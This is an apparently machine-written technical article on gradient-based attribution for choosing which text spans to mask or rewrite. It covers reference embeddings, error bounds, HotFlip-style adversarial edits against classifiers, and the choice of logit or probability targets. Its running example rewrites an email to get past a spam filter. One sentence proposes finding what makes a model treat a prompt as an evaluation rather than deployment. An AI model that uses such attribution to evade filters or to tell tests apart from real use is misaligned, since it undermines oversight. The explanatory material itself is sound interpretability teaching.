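# First-order gradient attribution for choosing which parts of a text to edit or mask

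## What gradient-based span selection does and where it came from

Gradient-based span selection finds the parts of a text that most affect the output of a language model or text classifier, so that a person or program can mask or rewrite only those parts. It belongs to a wider family of methods called input attribution, which score each piece of an input by its share in the output. Its appeal is that it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many pieces the text has.

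Suppose a spam filter flags an email from a dentist's office, and the office wants to get it through while changing as little of it as possible. The email has 200 tokens (roughly, words and pieces of words). Splitting it into ten-token phrases gives 20 candidates, and someone has to pick the two or three to rewrite. They could read the email and guess, but a filter's score can depend on a phrase that no reader would suspect.

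The same problem comes up with prompts for language models. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer whose prompt asks a model to recommend restaurant dishes. The model tells a diner who can't eat eggs that quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". Gradient scores, summed by sentence, point to a line in one of the prompt's worked examples. That line correctly says that onion soup contains onions, which the example's diner dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup anyway. The developer corrects that line and runs the prompt again. The scores marked the line before the error, so a person still had to read the example to find the mistake.

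### Tokens, scores and gradients

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a token embedding for each one and does arithmetic on vectors from there on. A token embedding is a vector, often several thousand numbers long, that represents the token at the model's input. A span here is a run of consecutive tokens that one masks or edits as a unit.

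At the other end, the model produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. A classifier has one logit for each label, and a language model has one for each possible next token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). For example, a spam filter with a logit of 2 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam" gives "spam" a probability of 0.88. Researchers often prefer the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which here is about −0.13. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The target score is the single number one chooses to explain.

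The gradient of the target score gives the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in each number in the token embeddings. If every embedding has 4,096 entries, the gradient for the dentist's email, which has 200 tokens, has 819,200 entries, grouped into one vector per token. Editing a word replaces one embedding with another, which is a larger change than the tiny ones the gradient describes. The method uses the gradient to estimate the effect of that replacement, and many of its potential errors come from this approximation.

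A backward pass computes the gradient. First, a forward pass runs the model from the embeddings to the target score and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse. At each one, it uses the chain rule to turn the derivative with respect to the operation's output into the derivative with respect to its input, until it reaches the embeddings. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to work out how to adjust the model's weights. Attribution leaves the weights unchanged and keeps only the derivatives with respect to the embeddings.

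### Masking, deleting and replacing

One can delete, mask or replace a suspicious span, and these edits are easy to confuse. Deleting removes the tokens, so the text gets shorter and every later token moves to an earlier position. Masking keeps the token positions but hides their content. Replacing puts other words in the span's place ("act now" becomes "please call us"), which removes one piece of content and adds another.

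One can mask a token by replacing it with a special mask token, setting its embedding to zeros, or blocking the rest of the text from drawing on it through attention. Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information between positions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows in its appendix that blocking attention to a token leaves the remaining tokens with the same computation as deleting it and keeping their original position numbers.

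The choice of mask matters because the mask itself may affect a model's output, as well as the missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding comes to represent the absence of information. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and include most of the familiar chatbots, have no such embedding, and their training never uses a zero vector to represent a missing word. When masking with zeros lowers an autoregressive model's score, some of the drop may come from the unusual input.

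Whatever version one picks, the direct way to find out how much a span matters is to remove it and run the model again. The resulting change in the target score is the span's leave-one-out effect. Writing $S(x)$ for the target score of the full text and $S(x_{\setminus i})$ for the score without span $i$, it is

$$\Delta_i = S(x_{\setminus i}) - S(x).$$

A negative value means the span was raising the score. For the dentist's email, with the "spam" logit as the target score, the phrases to rewrite are those with the most negative values. Some papers subtract in the opposite order. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), for instance, starts with the log-probability of a model's response given the full context and subtracts its log-probability with one passage removed, so a supporting passage gets a positive score.

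### The cost of testing every span

Leave-one-out measures each span's effect directly, so there is little reason to estimate the effects if enough compute is available to measure them. But it takes one forward pass for the unaltered text and another for each of the $n$ spans. The email needs 21 passes for its 20 phrases, or 201 for a value for every token.

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that training needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), which concerns a model for satellite data, counts two operations per parameter in an ordinary linear layer for each of the forward computation, the input gradient and the weight gradient. Attribution can skip the weight gradient, so one forward and one backward pass together take roughly as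 much arithmetic as two forward passes. The total is somewhat higher for long texts because the products inside attention have no weight gradients to skip.

General treatments of the mathematics give higher figures. In the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the multiple is often four to five. None of these multiples grows with the number of inputs, so the gradient's advantage over leave-one-out increases with the number of spans. If the gradient takes two passes' worth of computation, leave-one-out takes about ten times as much for the email's 20 phrases and a hundred times as much for its 200 tokens.

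Leave-one-out can be made faster, which removes some of that advantage. In an autoregressive model, removing a span doesn't change the intermediate results for the text before it, so software can store and reuse them. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel calculate that this saves about half the work of leave-one-out, and they measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. They also discarded unpromising paragraphs before testing sentences, and used a small model in place of a large one. With all of these combined, they report speed-ups of more than 300 times for models of around 70 billion parameters, though the resulting scores are approximations too.

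The backward pass also has drawbacks that a count of operations leaves out. It needs more memory, because intermediate results must be kept until the pass uses them. It requires access to the model's weights, whereas leave-one-out needs only the output scores, which matters to anyone who uses a model through a company's servers. Each pass also explains only one number. *DataDignity* (2026), a paper on tracing responses back to training data, describes this problem for a related calculation on a model's internal states, where one backward pass per response takes much less computation than testing every candidate but still adds up over many responses.

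For one email and a small spam filter, saving computation is a weak reason to use gradients. Twenty-one passes take almost no time, so the office may as well run them. The saving becomes a strong reason when the text has thousands of tokens and the model is large, or when an editing program has to choose spans again after every change.

### From pixels to sentences

The method came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a network's score for a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one, with the derivatives of the score as the weights. A single backward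 pass computes all of these derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and called the result a saliency map.

To show that the maps picked out something real, they used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, a standard image-recognition contest. Their system got 46.4% of images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained without any information about where the objects were, but it tests whether the map finds the object, which isn't quite the same as whether the network's score depends on those pixels. Around the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested that dependence directly by covering parts of an image and observing how the classifier's output changed, which is leave-one-out with grey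 patches in place of missing words.

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, extended the linear approximation to text and used it to select spans. Their network classified film reviews as positive or negative. It built an embedding for each sentence from its words, then an embedding for the review from its sentences. To score the parts of a review, they ran the network forward to get its prediction, computed the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) as if the opposite label were correct, and ran one backward pass.

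Denil and colleagues needed a derivative "with respect to a word", but a word, unlike a pixel, is not a number that can be increased or decreased. They therefore treated each word as a switch, set to 1, that multiplies the word's embedding. The derivative with respect to the switch is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which later papers call gradient × input. They used its absolute value as the word's score, scored sentences the same way using sentence embeddings, and kept the highest-ranking sentences.

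For evaluation, they trained a separate, much simpler classifier on full reviews and then gave it only the extracted sentences. Its accuracy was 83.04% on full reviews, 81.71% on the two top-ranked sentences from each review, 74.48% on two random sentences, and 68.62% on the first and last sentences, a common rule of thumb. So the gradient did find sentences full of opinion. The experiment didn't test whether those sentences drove the network's own prediction, because it never removed them and ran that network again. The two-stage design also made sentences easy to score, because each had its own embedding and hence its own score. In a transformer that works on tokens, sentence scores have to be computed by combining token scores.

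Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, stayed closer to the image version. They took the absolute value of the derivative for every dimension of every word's embedding and drew the results as heat maps, for three kinds of recurrent network (an older design that processes a sentence word by word). For "I hate the movie", all three gave "hate" the highest saliency. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", nearly all the saliency in the simplest network fell on the second clause. Yet that network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. The first clause must have caused the negative classification, despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not cope with highly nonlinear cases.

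A year later, two of them switched to testing the effect of words directly. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) criticised the earlier method for its "overly strong assumption" of linearity. They erased words one at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the classifier did better without them, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The sign of the score is useful for anyone who wants to edit a text, but taking the absolute value removes it.

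The same paper also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. This is harder than erasing words one at a time, because words can matter jointly when none of them matters much alone, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical (20 phrases have more than a million subsets). A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposed sets of words to remove and was rewarded for changing the label with few deletions.

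Both lines of work continue on current language models. *ABLE* (2026) compares models by their attributions. Its main experiments use gradient × input, partly because it takes a single forward and backward pass per sample. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) propose newer gradient-based scores and judge them by the effect of removing tokens.

### The working parts

Put together for editing, the procedure runs in this order:

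1. Choose the target score, for example the logit for "spam" or the log-probability of an unwanted reply.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient, one vector for each token.
3. Fix a reference embedding, the vector that each token's embedding would turn into under masking. It may be all zeros or the embedding of a mask token. The dot product of the gradient with the move from token to reference then estimates the effect on the score.
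4. Rank the tokens, either by the size of their scores alone or with attention to the sign.
5. Build spans by combining token scores into phrases or sentences; Tenney and colleagues simply add them up.
6. Edit the chosen spans by masking, deleting or rewriting them.
7. Check the result by running the model on the edited text. This costs one forward pass, and it is the first point at which anyone learns what the edit really does.

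## The first-order estimate of an edit's effect

The gradient is the slope of the target score at the original text. To predict the effect of masking, we assume that this slope stays constant along a path from the original text to the masked text.

### From the exact change to a single slope

Nobody can half-mask a word, but a model's arithmetic works on any vectors at its input, including ones that belong to no word. That makes it possible to move a span's embeddings gradually. Write $e_t$ for the token embedding at position $t$, $A$ for the set of positions in the span, and $r$ for the reference embedding. Each embedding in the span travels along a straight line,

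$$e_t(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_t + \alpha\, r, \qquad t \in A,\quad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

while the rest of the text stays as it is. At $\alpha = 0$ the span is intact, and at $\alpha = 1$ every token in it has turned into the reference.

Let $f(\alpha)$ be the target score at each point on the way. The real effect of this kind of masking is $f(1) - f(0)$, and the fundamental theorem of calculus expresses it as the slope added up along the line:

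$$\Delta_A = f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

So far nothing is approximate. The chain rule then splits the slope into one dot product per token,

$$f'(\alpha) = \sum_{t \in A} g_t(\alpha) \cdot (r - e_t),$$

where $g_t(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to the embedding at position $t$, taken at that point on the line. The vector $r - e_t$ holds the direction and distance that the token travels. Its dot product with the gradient is positive if the move heads in a direction that raises the score, negative if it heads in a direction that lowers it, and zero if it runs at right angles to the gradient.

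An exact answer would need the gradient at every point on the line. The first-order estimate keeps only the gradient at $\alpha = 0$, which is the one that a backward pass on the original text computes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_A = \sum_{t \in A} g_t \cdot (r - e_t).$$

This is the span's predicted masking effect, and a negative value means masking should lower the score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, use the same formula with a mask embedding to find the influential parts of a prompt. They differentiate a loss instead of a score, so the parts that help most have positive values.

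The gradient $g_t$ depends on neither the span nor the reference, so after one backward pass, trying different spans or another reference takes only some dot products. The estimate for a span is always the sum of the estimates for its tokens. If the effect of masking two words together differs from the sum of the effects of masking each one alone, the estimate doesn't include that difference.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

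Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "the" and "dull", and the target score is a classifier's logit for "positive". This example uses two-dimensional embeddings to keep the arithmetic simple, though real ones have thousands of dimensions. The mask embedding is (0.5, 0.5).

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Move to the mask | Predicted masking effect | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
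| superb | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.2) | (−1.5, −0.5) | −0.85 | 1.2 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| dull | (1, 2) | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.5, −1.5) | +0.75 | −1.1 |

For "superb", the calculation is 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.85. Masking it should therefore make the review look less positive, and masking "dull" should make it look more positive by 0.75. The predicted change for "the" is zero, even though it has the largest gradient norm of the three words. The score is very sensitive to some movements of that embedding, but the move to the mask is perpendicular to the gradient.

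The last column multiplies each gradient by the word's embedding. Its signs are the reverse of those in the previous column because gradient × input is the negative of the estimated effect of moving the embedding to zero. Its values are also larger for "superb" and "dull", partly because zero is further from both words than the mask is.

### What the estimate leaves out

Taylor's theorem gives the exact error of keeping only the first slope. Writing $d_t = r - e_t$ for the move of each token,

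$$\Delta_A - \hat{\Delta}_A = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, f''(\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad f''(\alpha) = \sum_{s \in A}\sum_{t \in A} d_s^{\top} H_{st}(\alpha)\, d_t,$$

where $H_{st}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the embeddings at positions $s$ and $t$. This remainder measures how much the slope changes on the way from the text to the reference. Suppose that the slope for "superb" starts at −0.85 and flattens steadily to −0.15 by the time the word has become the mask. The average slope is then −0.5, so masking really lowers the score by 0.5, and the remainder is +0.35.

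If $M$ is the strongest curvature anywhere along the line, in any direction in which the span's embeddings can move, the size of the error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, M \sum_{t \in A} \lVert r - e_t \rVert^2.$$

Two things make this small: a short move and a nearly straight response. Halving the distance to the reference halves the estimate but cuts the bound to a quarter, if $M$ stays the same. That is why a gradient is so accurate for tiny changes, and also why its accuracy there promises little about masking, where the distance from the word to the reference is whatever the embedding table makes it. Curvature matters only along the line, so a model can bend sharply in other directions without spoiling the estimate. (Some networks contain functions with corners, where second derivatives don't exist. The integral of the slope still gives the real effect, and the error then comes from jumps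 in the slope.)

The double sum also contains the effects of combining words, which the first-order estimate omits. Terms with $s = t$ come from each token's own curvature, and terms with $s \neq t$ come from interactions between tokens. A ten-token phrase has 45 pairs of tokens that could interact, so the estimate for a phrase has more possible sources of error than the estimate for a single word.

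The same expansion works on vectors deeper inside a model. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which tokens to drop from a model's written reasoning. They approximate how much the answer's log-probability would fall if a token's internal state were set to zero. They do this one layer at a time because zeroing every layer at once could compound the disturbances. They also note that their scores leave out interactions among tokens, layers and attention heads.

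The remainder is small if the model responds almost linearly over the distance that a person cares about. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ordinary training gives a model no incentive to do so, and someone handed a finished model might have no way to tell whether it does. The first claim seems right, but the second seems too pessimistic for an editor with a particular span in mind, who can mask it, run the model once and compare the actual change with the estimate.

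Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, added random noise to the token embeddings during training to make their attributions more reliable. This should discourage abrupt changes in the model's output near each embedding. It doesn't guarantee that the output changes linearly all the way to the reference, which may be much farther from the embedding than the noise extends.

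### Choosing the reference embedding

The reference determines which edit the estimate describes. It should be the mask embedding if the plan is to mask a word, or the new word's embedding if the plan is to substitute a particular word. People often want to know the effect of a word's absence, but many models have no vector that represents it.

A **zero** embedding is the easiest choice because it is available for every model. Denil and colleagues attached a switch to each word, and turning it from 1 to 0 also sets the word's embedding to zero.

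But the zero vector has no fixed meaning in an embedding table. Some models add a position embedding, a vector that marks a token's place in the text, to each token embedding before doing anything else. Suppose we add (1, 0) to every token embedding in the example and subtract (1, 0) from every position embedding. The sums don't change, so the model gives the same output for every text. But the embedding of "the" is now (1.1, 0.1), and its gradient × input has gone from 0 to 1. The prediction for masking "the" is still 0, because the mask embedding shifts by the same amount. Gradient × input therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of origin, which makes it hard to interpret as a fact about the model.

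**A mask embedding** is the most suitable reference when the model was trained on masked text. Ismail and colleagues use a model trained to fill in masked amino acids, the units of a protein sequence, with a quarter of each sequence masked. To raise or lower some property of a protein, they mask the amino acids that push it the wrong way and have the model fill in the gaps. They estimate each amino acid's influence from the gradient and the mask embedding (subtracting in the opposite order, so the signs are reversed), and in their tests the results were close to those of real masking. The estimate matches the edit as closely as it can, because its reference is the same token they then insert.

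*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* separates two conditions for judging a reference. "Validity" requires that the model was trained on the altered inputs, and "agreement" requires the predicted change to be within a stated tolerance of the real one. A trained mask token meets the validity condition, so the model's output with the mask in place reflects something it learned about missing words. The token does not by itself help with agreement, which for a first-order estimate means that the remainder is within the tolerance.

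In training, each position holds either a word or a mask, never a vector between the two. The paper's description of the whole line from mask to word as states the model trained on therefore seems too strong.

Most autoregressive models lack a trained mask token because their training text contains only real tokens, none of which means "a word belongs here but is hidden". Adding a mask token to the vocabulary later wouldn't help without further training, because its embedding would be a vector the model had never been trained on.

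Even a model that first learned with mask tokens can respond to them unreliably after further training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of BERT, an early model that learned by filling in masks, after further training to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in the labelled data. The classifier still outputs a probability, but that probability depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values of its weights.

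A drop in the score may come from the strangeness of the mask, and how much this matters is debatable. Hase and colleagues argue that the cause is not in doubt for a particular trained model, because replacing the word changed the output. They object instead that people take such explanations to show what the model learned from its data, when here the explanations partly show something else.

An editor needs to know whether the effect will carry over to the final edit. If the dentist's office plans to rewrite "act now", a predicted drop that only reflects the filter's response to a vector of zeros doesn't help.

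Retraining the model is one way to avoid this problem. Hase and colleagues also trained their classifiers on a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and afterwards the different ways of removing tokens had almost the same effect on accuracy. Retraining is reasonable for a small classifier that one owns, but someone studying a large existing model would end up explaining a different model.

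Even a mask that the model was trained on can affect the output in its own right. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) examines masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in masks over several steps. The experiment added 50 extra masks to the input and measured the gradient of the answer with respect to each of the other tokens. The gradients were markedly larger at the extra masks than at ordinary words. Because these masks were added to the text and didn't replace any words, the result doesn't show that masking a word gives misleading answers.

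**An end-of-text or padding embedding** is a makeshift reference for models without a mask token. The end-of-text token is familiar to a model trained with one, but it marks the boundary between documents, so using it as the reference for a word in mid-sentence estimates the effect of splitting the text there. Padding extends short texts to the length of the longest one in a batch. Software normally hides it from the rest of the text, so the model has little chance to learn what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts both padding and zeros as unfamiliar inputs for autoregressive models.

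**An average embedding** is easier to interpret than it looks. If $p_w$ is the weight of word $w$ in the average, then

$$g_t \cdot \Big(\sum_w p_w e_w - e_t\Big) = \sum_w p_w\, g_t \cdot (e_w - e_t).$$

The estimated effect of replacing a token's embedding with an average of word embeddings is the average of the estimated effects of replacing the token with each word. The average can weight the words equally or by how likely each is in that position. Weighting by likelihood brings the reference closer to a plausible substitute. The equality holds only for the estimates, because a real model's response to one blended vector can be quite different from its average response to real words.

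*TABES* (2026) uses a weighted average in the opposite direction to help a masked diffusion model choose which gap to fill next. It starts at the mask embedding and moves towards the average of the word embeddings, weighted by the model's probability for each word. The gradient then estimates how filling the gap would change the model's uncertainty about the masked positions.

**A particular word** is the most concrete reference. Here are the predicted effects on the "positive" logit in the example for five references, with the average taken over the three words:

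| Token | Zero | Mask | Average | Replace with "superb" | Replace with "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | −1.20 | −0.85 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.30 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| dull | +1.10 | +0.75 | +0.38 | +0.10 | 0 |

The word "the" has no predicted effect under the first three references, but replacing it with "superb" or "dull" moves the score by one unit in either direction. Replacing "dull" with "superb" is predicted to raise the score by only 0.10, much less than masking "dull". So a word can be a good one to replace even if masking it has little predicted effect, and editors should be careful about using masking scores to choose which words to replace.

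### HotFlip and the search over replacements

The best-known early use of word-specific references was for attacks on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, looked for the change of one character that would most increase a classifier's loss. They described each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place for that character and 0 everywhere else. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another, so the first-order estimate is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

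$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}},$$

where $J$ is the loss and $x$ is the one-hot vector. An embedding lookup multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding table, so each entry equals the gradient at the embedding, dotted with the embedding of that character. The difference is $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$, the same formula as before with $e_b$ as the reference.

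The first-order estimate saves much more computation for replacements than for masking, because there are many more possible replacements. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token email has about ten million possible single-token changes. One forward pass, one backward pass, and one multiplication by the embedding table are enough to estimate the effect of every change.

To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one instead of adding up estimates made on the original text. A beam search keeps the most promising partly edited texts at each step. With recomputing, each gradient is used to estimate only one further change, and the estimates account for some interactions between changes because each new gradient reflects the edits made so far.

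The target was a character-level recurrent network that sorted news stories into four categories. It gave a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, a 57% probability of being world news. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the network classify the story as science and technology with 95% probability. The search could change up to a tenth of the characters in a story, and it caused a misclassification more than 90% of the time, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong category.

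Attacking a word-level sentiment classifier while preserving the meaning was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and an embedding pointing in nearly the same direction, among other restrictions. They found 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. These results show that first-order estimates can find damaging edits in classifiers of that period. The experiments counted successful attacks and didn't compare predicted with real changes in the loss, so they don't show how accurate the individual estimates were.

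### Why deletion doesn't fit

All of these references leave the number of positions unchanged, but deletion reduces it. Removing ten tokens from the dentist's email turns a list of 200 vectors into a list of 190, and no straight line connects the two. A rewrite with more or fewer tokens than the original phrase has the same problem.

HotFlip gets round this by treating a deletion as a chain of replacements that shifts every later character one place to the left. This works because its network gives each word a fixed number of character slots, with padding at the end, so the chain stops at the end of the word. HotFlip also divides the total by the length of the combined change vector, so that long chains don't rank higher just because they contain more changes. The resulting score is useful for ranking edits, but it no longer predicts how much the loss will change.

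In a transformer, the chain of replacements would run to the end of the text. Deleting the first ten tokens of the email would mean replacing the embeddings at the first 190 positions with those of the remaining tokens, then removing the last ten positions. This shift may barely change the model's output, because the remaining words keep their order and neighbours. But the linear formula treats it as 190 separate word changes, each of which adds its squared distance to the error bound.

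Blocking attention to a span avoids the shift because the other tokens keep their position numbers. One can give each token an on/off switch that controls attention to it, then differentiate the score with respect to the switches. This is also a first-order estimate, but it estimates the effect of changing the attention calculation and uses no reference embedding.

Hase and colleagues built a search of this kind, modelled on HotFlip, to find which words most affected a BERT classifier when kept or removed. They compared it with trying random sets of words, limiting both methods to the same number of passes, typically 1,000. Random search found better sets in 19 of the 20 comparisons in their main results. With that many passes, it could measure the real effect of hundreds of candidates, so the computation saved by estimating effects from gradients gave little advantage.

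## Choosing the model score to differentiate

A gradient describes how one number changes, so which spans it highlights depends on the number chosen. When a dentist's office asks why its email went to spam, it may want to know why the filter chose "spam" over "personal", or over "promotions". An offer of free teeth whitening could explain the first choice but be irrelevant to the second.

### Logits, probabilities and losses

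For a label $c$, the usual candidates are its logit $z_c$, its probability $p_c$, its log-probability, and the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_c$ when $c$ is the correct label. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how their gradients are related:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c\, \nabla \log p_c.$$

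The sum runs over all the labels, including $c$. So the gradient of the log-probability of $c$ is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Differentiating a probability therefore already compares the label with the other labels, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes for image classifiers.

The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_c$, which is the same for every token in the text. The gradient of the loss is the log-probability's gradient with the sign reversed. The most important tokens in a given text are therefore the same under all three scores, and only the single logit can give different ones.

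With two labels, writing $p$ for the probability of the first, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\, \nabla (z_1 - z_2).$$

The probability thus ranks the tokens within one text exactly as the logit difference does. The two can rank tokens from different texts differently, because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.1 at $p = 0.88$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A program that edits every phrase whose estimated effect on the probability exceeds a threshold would therefore tend to skip the emails that the filter classifies most confidently.

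The same factor can make the estimates far too small. Suppose the logit difference is 6, which gives "spam" a probability of 0.9975, and masking a phrase would reduce the difference linearly to 0. The probability would fall by almost 0.5, but its gradient predicts a fall of 0.015. The gradient of the log-probability also predicts a fall of 0.015, when the real fall is 0.69. The gradient of the logit difference correctly predicts a fall of 6, and one can then convert the new difference into a probability. The softmax causes all of the error in this example, but saturation inside the network can make the estimate wrong for any of these scores.

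The log-probability does better when the label is unlikely. For two labels, its factor is $1-p$, which is close to 1 when $p$ is small, so it is a reasonable score for making an unlikely output more likely.

With three labels, the choice of score can change which phrase comes first. Suppose the filter gives the email a probability of 0.6 for "spam", 0.3 for "promotions" and 0.1 for "personal", and the gradients of the logits give these predicted masking effects for two phrases:

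| Target score | "free whitening" | "confirm your details" |
|---|---|---|
| "spam" logit | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| "promotions" logit | −3.0 | 0 |
| "personal" logit | +1.0 | 0 |
| "spam" log-probability | 0 | −0.6 |
| "spam" logit minus "promotions" logit | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| "spam" logit minus "personal" logit | −3.0 | −1.5 |

The office should edit "free whitening" first if it wants its email treated as personal. If the promotions folder is good enough, it should rewrite "confirm your details" instead, because masking "free whitening" would raise the score for "spam" relative to "promotions".

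The estimate of zero for the log-probability is misleading. If all three logits changed by the predicted amounts, masking "free whitening" would cut the probability of "spam" from 0.6 to 0.22 and raise "personal" to 0.74. The estimate misses this because it weights the change in the "personal" logit by that label's original probability, which is only 0.1. With only a few labels, one can run a backward pass for each logit and apply the softmax to the predicted logits.

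### The trouble with a single logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a more basic objection to differentiating one logit. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every label } i.$$

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every text. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, it can make "the" the most important word in the email, so two filters that behave identically could have completely different important words.

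Lerma and Lucas built such a model in a second paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They took VGG19, a standard image classifier, and added to every logit a multiple of the activity in the top-left corner of a late layer. They then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal features. When the maps were based on a logit, the highlighted area moved to the top-left corner, whether the target class was a football or a dog, but maps based on the probability stayed the same.

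Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that something similar might arise by accident, but they added this term deliberately, and their experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary models.

Actually masking the span and rerunning the model doesn't solve the problem if one still measures the logit, because the leave-one-out effect changes by $g(x_{\setminus i}) - g(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using the change in probability or accuracy for such tests.

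Subtracting one logit from another does solve it:

$$(z_a + g) - (z_b + g) = z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The difference depends only on the two probabilities, so nobody can change it without changing the model's outputs. (Some two-label classifiers produce just one logit and convert it directly into a probability. That logit is already a difference, and the objection doesn't apply to it.)

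Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradients of the loss can also be unreliable, because adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its slope enormously. A ripple could do the same to a logit difference. Actually masking the text would expose the problem, because the ripple would hardly change the measured effect.

Single logits are still popular. MiCE, a method for editing classifier inputs, uses one, and a method for language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains the next token's logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some evidence for using logits. It found that, in tests on images, gradient-based methods located the relevant region better with logits than with probabilities. The logit-shift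 argument shows that a logit's gradient can be meaningless, but the gradient could still be useful in many trained models. For choosing edits, the difference of two logits removes this risk and also takes only one backward pass.

### Contrastive scores

A contrastive score is the difference between the scores of two possible outputs. It is especially useful for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input for "barking" alone tends to highlight the preceding word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop". Similarly, an editor who wants to find what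 makes a model treat a prompt as a test could subtract the model's logit for "Deployment" from its logit for "Evaluation".

To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which word is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good attribution should rank "teenagers" highly. They measured the ranking by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For this kind of sentence, contrasting the two pronouns raised this score for gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.497 to 0.860.

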